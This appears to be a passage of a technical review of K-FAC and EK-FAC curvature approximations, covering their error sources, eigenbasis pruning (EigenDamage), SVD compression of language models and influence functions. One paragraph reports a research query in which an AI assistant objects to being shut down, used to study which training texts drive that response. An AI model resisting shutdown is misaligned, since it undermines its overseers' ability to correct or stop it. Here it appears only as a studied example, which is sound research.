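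They also found a sampling problem that applies to any such comparison. With 20,480 gradients, more than the number of dimensions, the large eigenvalues remained accurate on fresh data, but the small ones were severe underestimates. This is because an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is partly a direction in which that sample happened to vary little. The bias is probably milder for EK-FAC, whose eigenvectors come from two much smaller matrices. It is also easy to avoid, because EK-FAC needs a second pass over data anyway, and that pass can use different text.

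### Errors in the eigenvalues and in the eigenvectors

EK-FAC corrects only K-FAC's eigenvalues, so it removes most of the error if the eigenvalues are the main source. Error from the eigenvectors would remain and would put the components themselves in doubt. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) separates the two sources in small networks trained on 8 by 8 images of digits. It replaces the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, then keeps only the blocks for single layers, then replaces those blocks with EK-FAC, which introduces the Kronecker-factored eigenvectors, and finally with K-FAC, which introduces the wrong eigenvalues.

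| Network (16 units wide) | Share of total error from eigenvectors | Share from eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 8, 10 epochs | 29.6% | 60.2% |
| Depth 8, 100 epochs | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| Depth 8, 1,000 epochs | 50.7% | 41.0% |
| Depth 4, 100 epochs | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| Depth 1, 100 epochs | 28.5% | 64.8% |

In most settings, more of the error came from the eigenvalues, which the correction targets, than from the eigenvectors. In the network trained longest, however, the eigenvectors accounted for half the error. This result is arguably the most relevant to interpretability research, which studies networks after training, although the total error was also smaller by then. The error measure is based on how well each approximation inverts the Hessian, so it depends heavily on low-curvature directions.

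Hong and colleagues also compared the subspace spanned by the top 20% of eigenvectors with its exact counterpart. The overlap rose during training but fell markedly with depth. This is worrying for language models, which are far deeper than eight layers, but the experiments included no transformers. Even a high overlap would not show that individual eigenvectors were right, because rotating them within the subspace leaves the overlap unchanged.

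The share of the error attributed to eigenvalues or eigenvectors depends on how the split is defined. Liu and colleagues prove that the misfit between two matrices splits into a term for mismatched eigenvalues, compared in order of size, and a term for misaligned eigenvectors. Applied to the two-mechanism example in the turned basis, their formula attributes the whole error to the eigenvalues, because EK-FAC's matrix there is ¼I, which has no preferred eigenvectors to misalign. The stepwise method of Hong and colleagues would attribute the whole error to the eigenvectors, because EK-FAC and K-FAC give the same matrix. The stepwise answer is more useful for interpretation, because turning the basis back removes the error and no change to the eigenvalues can.

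Some optimizers also treat the eigenvectors and eigenvalues separately. SOAP runs Adam, the standard training algorithm, in a similar basis, made up of the eigenvectors of the averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the weight gradient. In *Purifying Shampoo*, Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues (2025) trained two image models with an optimizer of this kind, recomputing the eigenvectors only every 100 steps but correcting the eigenvalues at every step. It matched or beat a version that used outdated eigenvalues and took its step sizes from Adam. Outdated eigenvectors evidently harm training less than outdated eigenvalues do, but the same may not be true for interpretation, because researchers try to interpret the eigenvectors themselves.

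### Other Kronecker fits

Better eigenvectors require different factors. Several alternatives to K-FAC differ from it only in how much each example counts. For the gradient g aᵀ of a single example, the formulas of Liu and colleagues give a gradient factor proportional to E[w ggᵀ], with these weights:

| Fit | Weight w of each example in the gradient factor |
|---|---|
| K-FAC | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | aᵀA⁻¹a |
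| Von Neumann | aᵀa |
| Frobenius | aᵀAa |

Here A is the fit's own activation factor. Computing A uses the same weights, with g and G in place of a and A. The Frobenius fit, which is the best single Kronecker product in the Frobenius norm, gives most weight to examples whose activations lie along directions where activations are usually large. The Kullback-Leibler fit measures activations relative to their usual size in each direction, so a typical activation along a minor direction counts as much as one along a major direction.

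Once EK-FAC replaces the eigenvalues, these fits differ only in their eigenvectors. In the GPT-2-style model, the Frobenius fit came closest to the leading eigenvector, while the Kullback-Leibler fit had the higher overlap for most larger subspaces. The better choice therefore depends on whether a researcher wants the few directions of highest curvature or a reasonable approximation of the whole layer's curvature. In a transformer, the choice also depends on how the fit treats text positions. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) notes that the best single Kronecker product for a whole sequence mainly reflects the token pairs that dominate the Fisher matrix.

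None of these weights helps with the two equally frequent mechanisms, because both have activations and gradients of the same size. A second Kronecker product does help. Koroko and colleagues tested several sums of two products, including one that keeps K-FAC and adds the best possible correction. In the example, with Z = diag(1, −1), this gives

F = ¼ I ⊗ I + ¼ Z ⊗ Z,

which is exact. Unlike I, Z has distinct eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors must be the neuron axes, and the curvatures along them are ¼(1 + 1) = ½ for the two real links and ¼(1 − 1) = 0 for the crossed ones. The second term thus recovers the axes that A and G leave undetermined.

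In general, when K-FAC's two factors are invertible, some set of rank-one matrices makes both terms of a two-product fit diagonal, so the predicted increases in loss from removing them still add. These matrices usually aren't perpendicular, which might be an advantage for features in superposition. Koroko and colleagues used the fits only for training. Their sums of two products were more accurate than K-FAC and trained the autoencoders faster, with computation of the same order.

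Adding more Kronecker products has diminishing returns, at least for a whole network. In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026) used the empirical Fisher to approximate the full Hessian of a two-layer network with about 8,000 weights, including the blocks that link the layers. One Kronecker product explained 3.2% of the Hessian's squared size, and sixteen explained 29.9%. Replacing the approximation's diagonal with exact values, in the original weight coordinates, raised these figures to 17.8% and 42.3%.

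The blocks between layers also matter. Yusupov and colleagues applied the method to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that compressing strongly linked layers together did more damage than the total damage from compressing each one alone. Fitting each layer more accurately, with EK-FAC or extra Kronecker products, cannot predict this additional damage.

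## Pruning a network in the eigenbasis

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. EigenDamage, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds on two older methods for deleting individual weights, but it prunes in the eigenbasis. Under the K-FAC approximation, the total damage from several deletions in that basis is the sum of the damage from each.

### Two ways to score a weight

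Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), from 1990, scores each weight by how much the loss should rise if that weight alone becomes zero. At a minimum of the loss, this is

½ θ_k² H_kk,

where θ_k is the weight and H_kk is the curvature along it. A small weight can therefore be worth keeping if its curvature is high. But OBD ignores the off-diagonal entries of H, so it takes no account of other weights that do the same job.

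Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), from 1993, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletion. The predicted loss increase is then

½ θ_k² / [H⁻¹]_kk.

This is never more than the OBD score, because making no adjustment is always an option.

Wang and colleagues use an example with three weights to show that OBS is not always better. Each weight equals 1, and their curvatures are 1, 1 and 0.5. The first two are nearly interchangeable, with H_12 = 0.99. The only other link, between the second and third, is weak, with H_23 = 0.01.

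| | OBD | OBS |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one weight | the third; loss rises by 0.25 | the first; loss rises by 0.01 |
| Delete two weights | the second and third; predicted rise 0.75, actual 0.76 | the first and second; predicted rise 0.02, actual 1.99 |

When OBS deletes one weight, it removes one of the two near-duplicates and roughly doubles the other, which barely increases the loss. When it deletes two, it removes both, because each weight's low score is calculated on the assumption that the other stays and can compensate. Deleting one weight at a time and recomputing the scores after each deletion would avoid this mistake and increase the loss by a total of 0.25, but this is too slow for a network with millions of weights.

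Rotating the coordinates also solves the problem. The rotation replaces the first two weights with their sum and difference, each scaled to unit length. The sum has a coefficient of √2 and a curvature of 1.99, while the difference has a coefficient of 0 and a curvature of 0.01. The OBD scores are 1.99 for the sum, 0 for the difference and 0.25 for the third weight. Deleting the two lowest-scoring coordinates raises the loss by 0.25, exactly as predicted, and the remaining coordinate needs no adjustment.

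### From scores to a smaller layer

EigenDamage rotates each layer into the eigenbasis and applies OBD there. Removing the component u_i v_jᵀ sets C_ij to zero, so its score is

½ C_ij² λ_i μ_j.

OBS would give the same scores if K-FAC were exact, because the curvature matrix would be diagonal in these coordinates. The method then has three steps:

1. Add up the scores in each row of C, which gives the cost of removing the output direction u_i, and in each column, which gives the cost of removing the input direction v_j.
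2. Rank the directions from all layers together and remove the lowest-scoring share, but never more than 95% of those in any one layer.
3. Train the pruned network further (fine-tuning) to recover lost accuracy.

In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the four components have scores of 4, 1, 0.04 and 0.01. The totals are 5 for u_1, 0.05 for u_2, 4.04 for v_1 and 1.01 for v_2. EigenDamage would therefore remove u_2 first. Removing v_2 as well would bring the combined score of the removed components to 1.05 rather than 1.06, because the totals for u_2 and v_2 both include the component u_2 v_2ᵀ.

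EigenDamage removes whole rows and columns because scattered zeros in a matrix don't make computation faster on ordinary hardware. The pruned layer is a chain of three smaller matrices. The first projects the input onto the remaining v_j, the second applies the remaining coefficients, and the third uses the remaining u_i to map the result back to the original outputs. This "bottleneck" has the same number of inputs and outputs as the original layer, so the rest of the network needs no changes.

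The two projections also have to be stored. In a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, keeping half the directions on each side would make the layer 25% larger. The three matrices together are smaller than W only if fewer than about 41% of the directions remain on each side. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, are much better suited to the method. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels, while EigenDamage's projections need only one number for each pair of channel and direction. Keeping half the directions on each side reduces such a layer to 36% of its original size.

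### Accuracy after pruning

Wang and colleagues tested EigenDamage on convolutional image classifiers against four Hessian-based methods of their own that remove whole channels in the original coordinates. Two add up separate OBD or OBS scores for the weights in each channel, and the other two use K-FAC to account for correlations within the channel. The table gives test accuracy after one round of pruning and 150 epochs of fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

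| Network and dataset | Pruning ratio | Unpruned | EigenDamage | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 94.17% | 93.98% | 94.00–94.09% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 94.17% | 92.29% | 91.92–92.92% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 60% | 78.17% | 75.51% | 75.16–75.98% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 78.17% | 65.72% | 58.20–63.62% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 73.34% | 65.18% | 58.07–60.70% |
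| PreResNet29, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 75.70% | 65.11% | 32.77–36.44% |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 61.56% | 58.20% | 51.10–53.82% |

The choice of coordinates made almost no difference for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. It mattered more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, especially when pruning removed most of the network.

The PreResNet29 result exaggerates EigenDamage's advantage because the pruning ratio counts channels or directions instead of weights. EigenDamage kept 7.7% of the weights in that test, while the other methods kept 1.4% to 2.1%. At a pruning ratio of 70%, the simplest of the other methods kept 6.6% of the weights and reached 55.02% accuracy. This fairer comparison reduces the gap from nearly 30 points to about 10. The pruned networks were much closer in size for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, where EigenDamage kept 2.7% of the weights and the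 others kept 2.0% to 2.5%.

Fine-tuning can repair a poor choice of what to delete, so the training loss immediately after pruning tests the scores more directly. When EigenDamage removed 80% of the weights of VGG19 on CIFAR-10, this loss hardly rose. The methods that pruned in the original coordinates raised it to about the loss of a network that gives every class the same probability.

Because the quadratic approximation can fail for large steps, Wang and colleagues also tested pruning in several rounds, with fine-tuning and a new eigenbasis each time. Each new basis can be multiplied into the old one, so the layer remains a chain of three matrices. Pruning in rounds made a widened ResNet32 ten times smaller and cut its computation to an eighth, with negligible loss of accuracy.

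### Curvature is not use

The pruning score combines a component's curvature mass, λ_i μ_j, with its coefficient in the weights, C_ij. If activations vary a lot along an input direction that W maps to zero, the direction's components can have high curvature, but their coefficients are all zero.

For example, suppose a layer has one output, whose gradient has mean square 1, and two uncorrelated inputs with mean squares 100 and 1. If W = (0, 1), the curvatures are 100 and 1, but the pruning scores are 0 and ½. Keeping only the component with higher curvature would delete the only weight the layer uses. The high curvature does mean that raising the unused weight from 0 to 0.1 would increase the loss by ½, as much as deleting the working weight.

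The score can be written as ½ (C_ij² μ_j) λ_i, where C_ij² μ_j is the mean square of the signal that the component sends to the output and λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to that signal. The score is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the network uses the component on average, although it relies on K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent. Curvature alone does not estimate how much a component is used, which is a reason for care with methods that rank components by curvature, such as the memorization edit of Merullo and colleagues.

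Activation variance also doesn't measure how much a network uses a direction. SliceGPT shrinks a transformer's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to, by removing the directions in which activations vary least. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) also accounts for how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. With 30% of the directions removed from Llama 3.2 3B, this method gave a KL divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.94, compared with 1.58 for SliceGPT. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT (lower is better).

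Successful pruning in the eigenbasis is evidence that removing several directions together increases the loss by nearly the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Pruning also works better because correlated activations have little variance along many of the eigenvectors, so removing those directions increases the loss only slightly. Neither fact shows that a direction has a meaning, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate what any direction responds to.

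EigenDamage's pruning accuracy can show which spaces matter, but not whether the individual eigenvectors are the right axes within them. Before fine-tuning, the pruned layer is P_out W P_in, where P_out and P_in project onto the spaces spanned by the remaining u_i and v_j. Rotating the remaining u_i among themselves, or the remaining v_j among themselves, leaves both projections unchanged, so it gives exactly the same network. EigenDamage also removes all the components that share a direction, so it never deletes a single component u_i v_jᵀ on its own.

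### Compressing language models with both factors

In *The LLM Surgeon*, van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023) scaled K-FAC pruning up to language models, including Llama 2 7B. They removed 20% to 30% of the rows and columns with little loss of performance. Unlike EigenDamage, their method deletes these in the original coordinates. It works in several rounds. In each round, it re-estimates the curvature and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for all of that round's deletions jointly. It scores each deletion separately, but re-estimating the curvature can reveal when a remaining weight has taken over the job of a deleted one.

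Other methods replace W with a matrix of low rank, as EigenDamage does, but choose the directions differently. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, use the fact that, if K-FAC is correct, the best approximation of a given rank comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of

G^½ W A^½.

In the eigenbasis, the entries of this matrix are √(λ_i μ_j) C_ij, and half the square of each entry is its EigenDamage score. EigenDamage deletes rows and columns of the matrix, while the SVD first rotates it again so that as few directions as possible account for most of the total score. In the two-by-two example, removing u_2 leaves a rank-one matrix and discards 0.05 of the total score, while the best rank-one approximation discards only 0.032.

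This matters for interpretation because the extra rotation, unlike the eigenbasis, depends on W. By K-FAC's measure, the most compact low-rank description of a layer generally uses mixtures of eigenbasis components. These mixtures are usually not orthogonal as weight matrices, but the predicted increase in loss from removing several of them is still the sum of the increases from removing each one.

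Both factors must also be estimated well. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) fitted them to whole-sequence gradients and sometimes had to correct the factors before they could be inverted. Thoma and colleagues trace the problem to the number of samples, since 256 sequences give a Fisher estimate of rank at most 256. Their method, KFAC-SVD, treats each of the roughly 500,000 tokens in those sequences as a sample. They compared the methods on Llama 3 8B, keeping 90% of the parameters in the compressed layers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.1 to 2,570 with the sequence-based factors, but only to 8.5 with the token-based ones. An SVD method that used only the activation factor reached 10.1.

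Most SVD methods for language models are one-sided in this way, as *IO-SVD* (2026) points out. They adapt to the layer's inputs but ignore how sensitive the network is to errors in different output directions. Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026), in *Complete-SVD*, measured what each factor contributes in Llama 2 7B, whose original perplexity was 5.5:

| Factors used | Perplexity, 80% of parameters kept | Perplexity, 60% kept |
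|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19,438 | 44,495 |
| Gradient factor only | 21.8 | 290.0 |
| Activation factor only | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| Both | 7.5 | 13.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from the activation factor, and the gradient factor adds a smaller improvement. The gradient factor in this test differed slightly from G because it gave equal weight to changes in the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens, while the Fisher matrix gives more weight to tokens that the model considers likely. Kalle and colleagues also tested a true Fisher version on three other models, using Wikipedia text to compute the factors. The Fisher version did better on multiple-choice benchmarks, but equal weighting gave lower perplexity on two other collections of text. Which output directions count as important therefore depends on which changes in the model's behavior a researcher wants to avoid.

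The results also depend on the text used to compute the factors. With both factors computed from Wikipedia, the compressed Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 7.5 on Wikipedia and 15.2 on C4, a collection of web text. With factors computed from C4, its perplexity was 9.9 on Wikipedia and 11.6 on C4.

The benefit of the gradient factor may also depend on how a method divides the parameter budget among layers. Thoma and colleagues compared KFAC-SVD with the activation-only method on Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. When every layer kept the same fraction of its parameters, KFAC-SVD had about 26% lower perplexity. With a better division of the budget, the two methods had nearly the same perplexity, and the activation-only method was about 0.3 points more accurate on benchmarks.

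Finding that better division required more than the predicted error within each layer. On Llama 3 8B with 60% of the parameters kept, giving every layer the same share resulted in a perplexity of 34.0. Choosing the shares to minimize the sum of the layers' relative errors raised it to 65.7. Using the measured effect of compressing each layer on the model's output lowered it to 27.6, and adding a larger penalty for errors in early layers lowered it to 16.1. This is further evidence that the damage from compression doesn't add up across layers, even if it nearly does within one.

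The eigenbasis can also speed up pruning in the original coordinates. *Two for the Price of One* (Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2026) presents CACTUS, a method that deletes individual weights while trying to minimize the loss increase that K-FAC predicts. CACTUS alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the weights to reduce the predicted loss. In the eigenbasis, each coefficient has its own equation, so this step needs only one division per coefficient. The second step returns to the original coordinates and sets the smallest weights to zero.

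Makni and colleagues used CACTUS to remove half of the weights from Qwen3-4B, which raised perplexity on C4 from 19.9 to 21.9. Perplexity rose to 22.6 with ALPS, which uses only activations, and to 23.5 with the method of van der Ouderaa and colleagues, which uses both factors. A good search procedure can evidently matter as much as including the gradient factor. CACTUS took 42 minutes on one GPU, while the van der Ouderaa method took over 20 hours on two GPUs, both more powerful.

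In the same test, the two-factor SVD had a perplexity of 94.2 at the same compression ratio. Keeping half of the ordinary weights therefore preserved the model far better than a low-rank approximation of the same size. But a low-rank approximation has to discard whole directions, so this result doesn't settle whether neuron axes are better than the eigenbasis. A more direct comparison would set half of the individual coefficients C_ij to zero, which none of these compression methods does.

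## Influence functions computed in the eigenbasis

An influence function estimates how a model's output on a query would differ if one training example had counted slightly more. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model for each example, which is infeasible for a language model. Influence functions use only the finished model, but they require the inverse of its curvature matrix, which EK-FAC makes practical to approximate.

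### From a training example to an output

Suppose training has minimized the average loss J(θ) over N examples. Now give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The gradient is zero at the new minimum:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Let r be the gradient of the loss on z. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H dθ/dε + r = 0, so the weights move at the rate

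dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ r.

The query is usually a prompt with a completion. If q is the gradient of the loss on the completion, the completion's log-probability changes at the rate

qᵀ H⁻¹ r.

This is the influence of the training example on the query. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding a second copy of the example, and −1/N to removing it. A positive influence means the example makes the completion more likely.

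The inverse accounts for the other training examples, which limit how far the weights can move. Even a small step along a high-curvature direction raises the loss on those examples, so the weights move much less in that direction than in one of low curvature.

In a real network H can have zero or negative eigenvalues, so the usual practice is to replace it with F + γI, where F is the Fisher matrix and γ is a positive number called the damping. EK-FAC treats each layer's block of F as diagonal in the eigenbasis, which reduces the inversion to one division per component. If q_ij and r_ij are the amounts of the two weight gradients along u_i v_jᵀ, the layer contributes

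Σ_ij q_ij r_ij / (s_ij + γ),

and the total influence is the sum over layers. A component contributes only if both the query's gradient and the training example's gradient contain some of it. Both gradients use the actual text, while s_ij uses labels sampled from the model.

### How a low-curvature component can dominate

Take two components with curvatures 10 and 0.01. The query's gradient along them is (2, 0.1) and the training example's is (3, 0.2).

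| Damping γ | High-curvature term | Low-curvature term | Influence | Share from low curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 2.000 | 2.600 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 0.599 | 1.000 | 1.599 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.039 | 0.611 | 6% |

The second component contributes only 0.02 to the plain dot product of the two gradients, compared with 6 from the first, but it contributes most of the influence when there is no damping. Because s_ij is the mean square of the gradient along a component, dividing by it compares each gradient with its usual size. That size is about 3.2 along the first component, where the gradients are 2 and 3, and only 0.1 along the second, where they are 0.1 and 0.2. Relative to their usual size, the gradients are therefore larger along the second component.

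Damping multiplies each undamped term by s_ij / (s_ij + γ). With γ = 0.5, that factor is 0.95 for the first component and 0.02 for the second. Damping can also change the sign of the influence. If the training example's gradient were (3, −0.2), its influence would be −1.4 (harmful) without damping and 0.53 (helpful) with γ = 0.5.

Low-curvature components still contribute to the influence after damping. When s_ij is far below γ, the term is close to q_ij r_ij / γ, the product of the two gradient components divided by a constant. A layer can have millions of such terms, so their sum may still matter to the total influence.

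### What the damped formula estimates

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum, which is rarely true of a real network. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Juhan Bae and others proposed in 2022, is a target that makes sense without that assumption. It is the set of weights that minimizes

D(θ, θ₀) + ε L(z, θ) + (γ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the finished model's weights and D is the average divergence between the new outputs and the original ones. For a language model D is a KL divergence, so it is the behavioral loss whose curvature is F. At ε = 0 the minimum is θ₀ itself, whether or not training had converged. Differentiating as before gives dθ/dε = −(F + γI)⁻¹ r, which is exactly the damped formula.

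Damping sets the penalty for moving the weights, in addition to its numerical role. The damped formula estimates how the finished network would change if further training pushed it toward one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to their current values. This change is more local than the effect of retraining from scratch.

### Influence in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They were the first to compute influence functions with EK-FAC and the first to apply influence functions to language models of this size. They used only the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately, and set the damping in each layer to 0.1 times the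 mean of that layer's s_ij. This damping would be about 0.5 in the two-component example.

To check the estimates, Grosse and colleagues computed the PBRF directly by optimization and measured its correlation with the estimated influence of 500 training examples. They tested small regression and image networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, for which they could only approximate the PBRF, even with many training steps. In every test, EK-FAC correlated better with the PBRF than the plain dot product of gradients. It was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older iterative method that often needs thousands of steps per query, and far faster for several queries. The result supports EK-FAC as a way to compute the damped formula, but they did not test how well the PBRF itself describes training. They expect it to miss large reorganizations such as the formation of new circuits.

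Because applying the inverse takes so little compute, most of the computation goes into gradients for candidate training texts. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most experiments, and processed many queries at once to share the work. To fit the queries in memory, they multiplied each query's gradient by the inverse curvature and compressed the result to a rank-32 matrix. They found that this compression caused negligible error in the 52-billion-parameter model. But for a much smaller GPT-2-style model, *Under the Influence* reports rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 between scores from the rank-32 method and scores from two other ways of applying K-FAC, though the comparison used just 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern.

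The connection between a query and its influential texts became more abstract as the models grew. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but little meaning. For the largest, they included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer is about to lose its human companions, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Similarly, for a math problem about selling clips, the influential texts included a legal text about elevator clips for the smallest model and worked mathematics for the largest. Influence across languages also increased with each larger model. In the smallest, English texts that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations.

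Because K-FAC drops the curvature between layers, the total influence splits exactly into one part per layer. Averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 sequences for each, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly from the lower layers to the upper ones. But for individual queries, the influence was mostly in the upper layers for memorized quotations and simple facts, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the influence from the middle third of the layers, the top sequences tended to be the most abstract. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the top sequence for the upper layers contained the answer, "Consumer Price Index", while the top sequence for the middle layers discussed trade deficits and consumer confidence without using that phrase.

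The even average may partly reflect the choice of damping. If all the gradients in a layer were ten times as large, its s_ij and its damping would both be 100 times as large, and its contribution would be unchanged. A layer therefore can't dominate merely because its gradients are large. The damping can't explain the differences between queries, because it was the same for all of them.

### How much the eigenvectors and eigenvalues contribute

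Agreement with the PBRF is one test of an influence estimate. Another is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which uses retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and predict how each model will do on a query by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

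Hong and colleagues used this test on the small digit classifiers they had used to measure each approximation's error. They trained 5,000 networks for each setting, with 50 random seeds for each of 100 subsets. LDS generally fell as the curvature matrix became less accurate, from the exact Hessian down to K-FAC. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total fall.

| Network | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Dropping links between layers | Kronecker-factored eigenvectors | K-FAC eigenvalues |
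|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8, width 16, 10 epochs | 72% | 13% | −2% | 18% |
| Depth 8, width 16, 100 epochs | 19% | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| Depth 8, width 16, 1,000 epochs | 5% | 47% | 9% | 39% |
| Depth 4, width 16, 100 epochs | 40% | 25% | 12% | 24% |
| Depth 1, width 16, 100 epochs | 12% | 9% | 34% | 46% |
| Depth 1, width 32, 100 epochs | 12% | 47% | 10% | 31% |
| Depth 1, width 64, 100 epochs | 19% | 25% | 21% | 35% |
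| Depth 1, width 128, 100 epochs | 14% | 43% | 10% | 32% |

(A negative share means that the step raised the score.)

The last column shows the share of the lost accuracy that the eigenvalue correction recovers, which ranges from 18% to 46%. In seven of the eight settings, this was larger than the share lost because of the eigenvectors. In the network trained for 1,000 epochs, the eigenvectors accounted for half of the error in the curvature matrix but only 9% of the drop in LDS, so influence scores can be fairly accurate even when the eigenvectors are not. However, the methods also differed less by that point in training, which makes the shares less meaningful.

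In language models, the correction seems to matter much less. *Under the Influence* trained GPT-2-style models with and without sentences containing a grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence scores could be used to find those sentences. The table gives the share of the ten most influential sentences that contained the pattern, averaged over four patterns, for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

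| Method | Damping setting 0.01 | Damping setting 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| EK-FAC | 55.4% | 56.1% |

The two methods also ranked individual sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. In the main experiments, K-FAC did better on all four patterns than a method that used no curvature. Using curvature therefore improved the results, but correcting the eigenvalues added almost nothing.

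Damping probably explains part of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded only eigenvalues below 0.0001, so errors in small eigenvalues could strongly affect their scores. Finding sentences that share a grammatical pattern is also an easier test than predicting the outcome of retraining. The correction is still worth making when the size of each term matters, but the language model results give little reason to expect it to improve rankings.

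Neither comparison measures everything that the eigenbasis discards. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, come closer with a method called ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it. To find x = (F + γI)⁻¹ q, ASTRA repeats the step

x ← x − α (P + γI)⁻¹ [(F + γI) x − q],

where P is EK-FAC's matrix and α is a step size. Starting from x = 0 with α = 1, the first step gives EK-FAC's answer. Later steps measure the remaining error with the full F, estimated on batches of data, and so bring back the interactions between components and between layers.

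ASTRA took hundreds of steps and reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging the scores from several trained models often raised the LDS to 0.6. On a convolutional network, ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The interactions that EK-FAC ignores can evidently matter a lot, at least in convolutional networks.

Current software offers EK-FAC as one option among several. Kronfluence, a PyTorch library for K-FAC and EK-FAC, handles models up to the size of Llama 3 8B. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it with mostly default settings to fit a separate EK-FAC block to each MLP layer studied. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for larger models and datasets that also includes methods based on the whole course of training. The paper compares four methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 50 queries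 and 400 retrained models.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivatives through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Approximate curvature at a few points during training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Approximate curvature of the finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients of the finished model | 0.184 |

EK-FAC's low score is due partly to its curvature estimate and partly to its use of only the finished model. Any method with that restriction misses the path that training took, even if it uses the exact Hessian. MAGIC avoids this problem but needs control of the training run, so it can't explain the pretraining of a model whose developer released only the final weights.

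Influence scores may also vary between runs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. In its test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, neither EK-FAC nor the paper's own method found convincing matches for a query, though there were only 400 training texts to choose from.

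### Reading influence by component

Every influence score is a sum over all the components, so an accurate score is evidence for the curvature estimate as a whole. It doesn't show that any one component has a meaning. The earlier example of two equally common mechanisms makes this concrete. With the axes turned by 45 degrees, every s_ij is ¼ and every component mixes the two mechanisms. Suppose the query uses the first mechanism and the training example uses the second. Without damping, the terms for the four components are

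1, −1, −1, 1,

which correctly add up to zero. If both use the first mechanism, all four terms are 1 and the influence is 4. The exact values are 0 and 2, so the turned basis ranks the training examples perfectly even though none of its components corresponds to a mechanism. Anyone reading the terms separately in the first case would find four sizable influences where there is none.

Likewise, rotating the axes within a group of components that have equal curvature changes the individual terms but not their sum. Strong damping makes this approximately true for all components whose curvature is far below γ, because their denominators are nearly equal. Influence scores therefore provide almost no evidence about which axes are right for these components.

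For example, to save memory in their largest model, Grosse and colleagues divided each layer's inputs and outputs into two halves and ignored the correlations between halves. Each eigenvector then has to lie within one half, so few of the original eigenvectors can have survived. Yet dividing the factors this way in the 810-million-parameter model only slightly lowered the correlation with the full EK-FAC scores.

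Like curvature, the influence formula does not include the coefficients C_ij, so a component can have a large influence term even when its coefficient is zero. Influence by component would therefore describe what the network could learn from an example, which may differ from what the component does now.

The closest published work to a component-by-component reading is by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, who sorted the components by curvature to study the errors caused by stopping an ordinary iterative solver too early. Without damping, and starting from zero, a component with curvature s reaches a fraction 1 − (1 − αs)^k of its final value after k steps of size α. With a step size of 0.09, a component with curvature 10 reaches 99% of its final value after two steps, while one with curvature 0.01 reaches only about 9% after 100. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping, because it leaves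 low-curvature components furthest below their final values.

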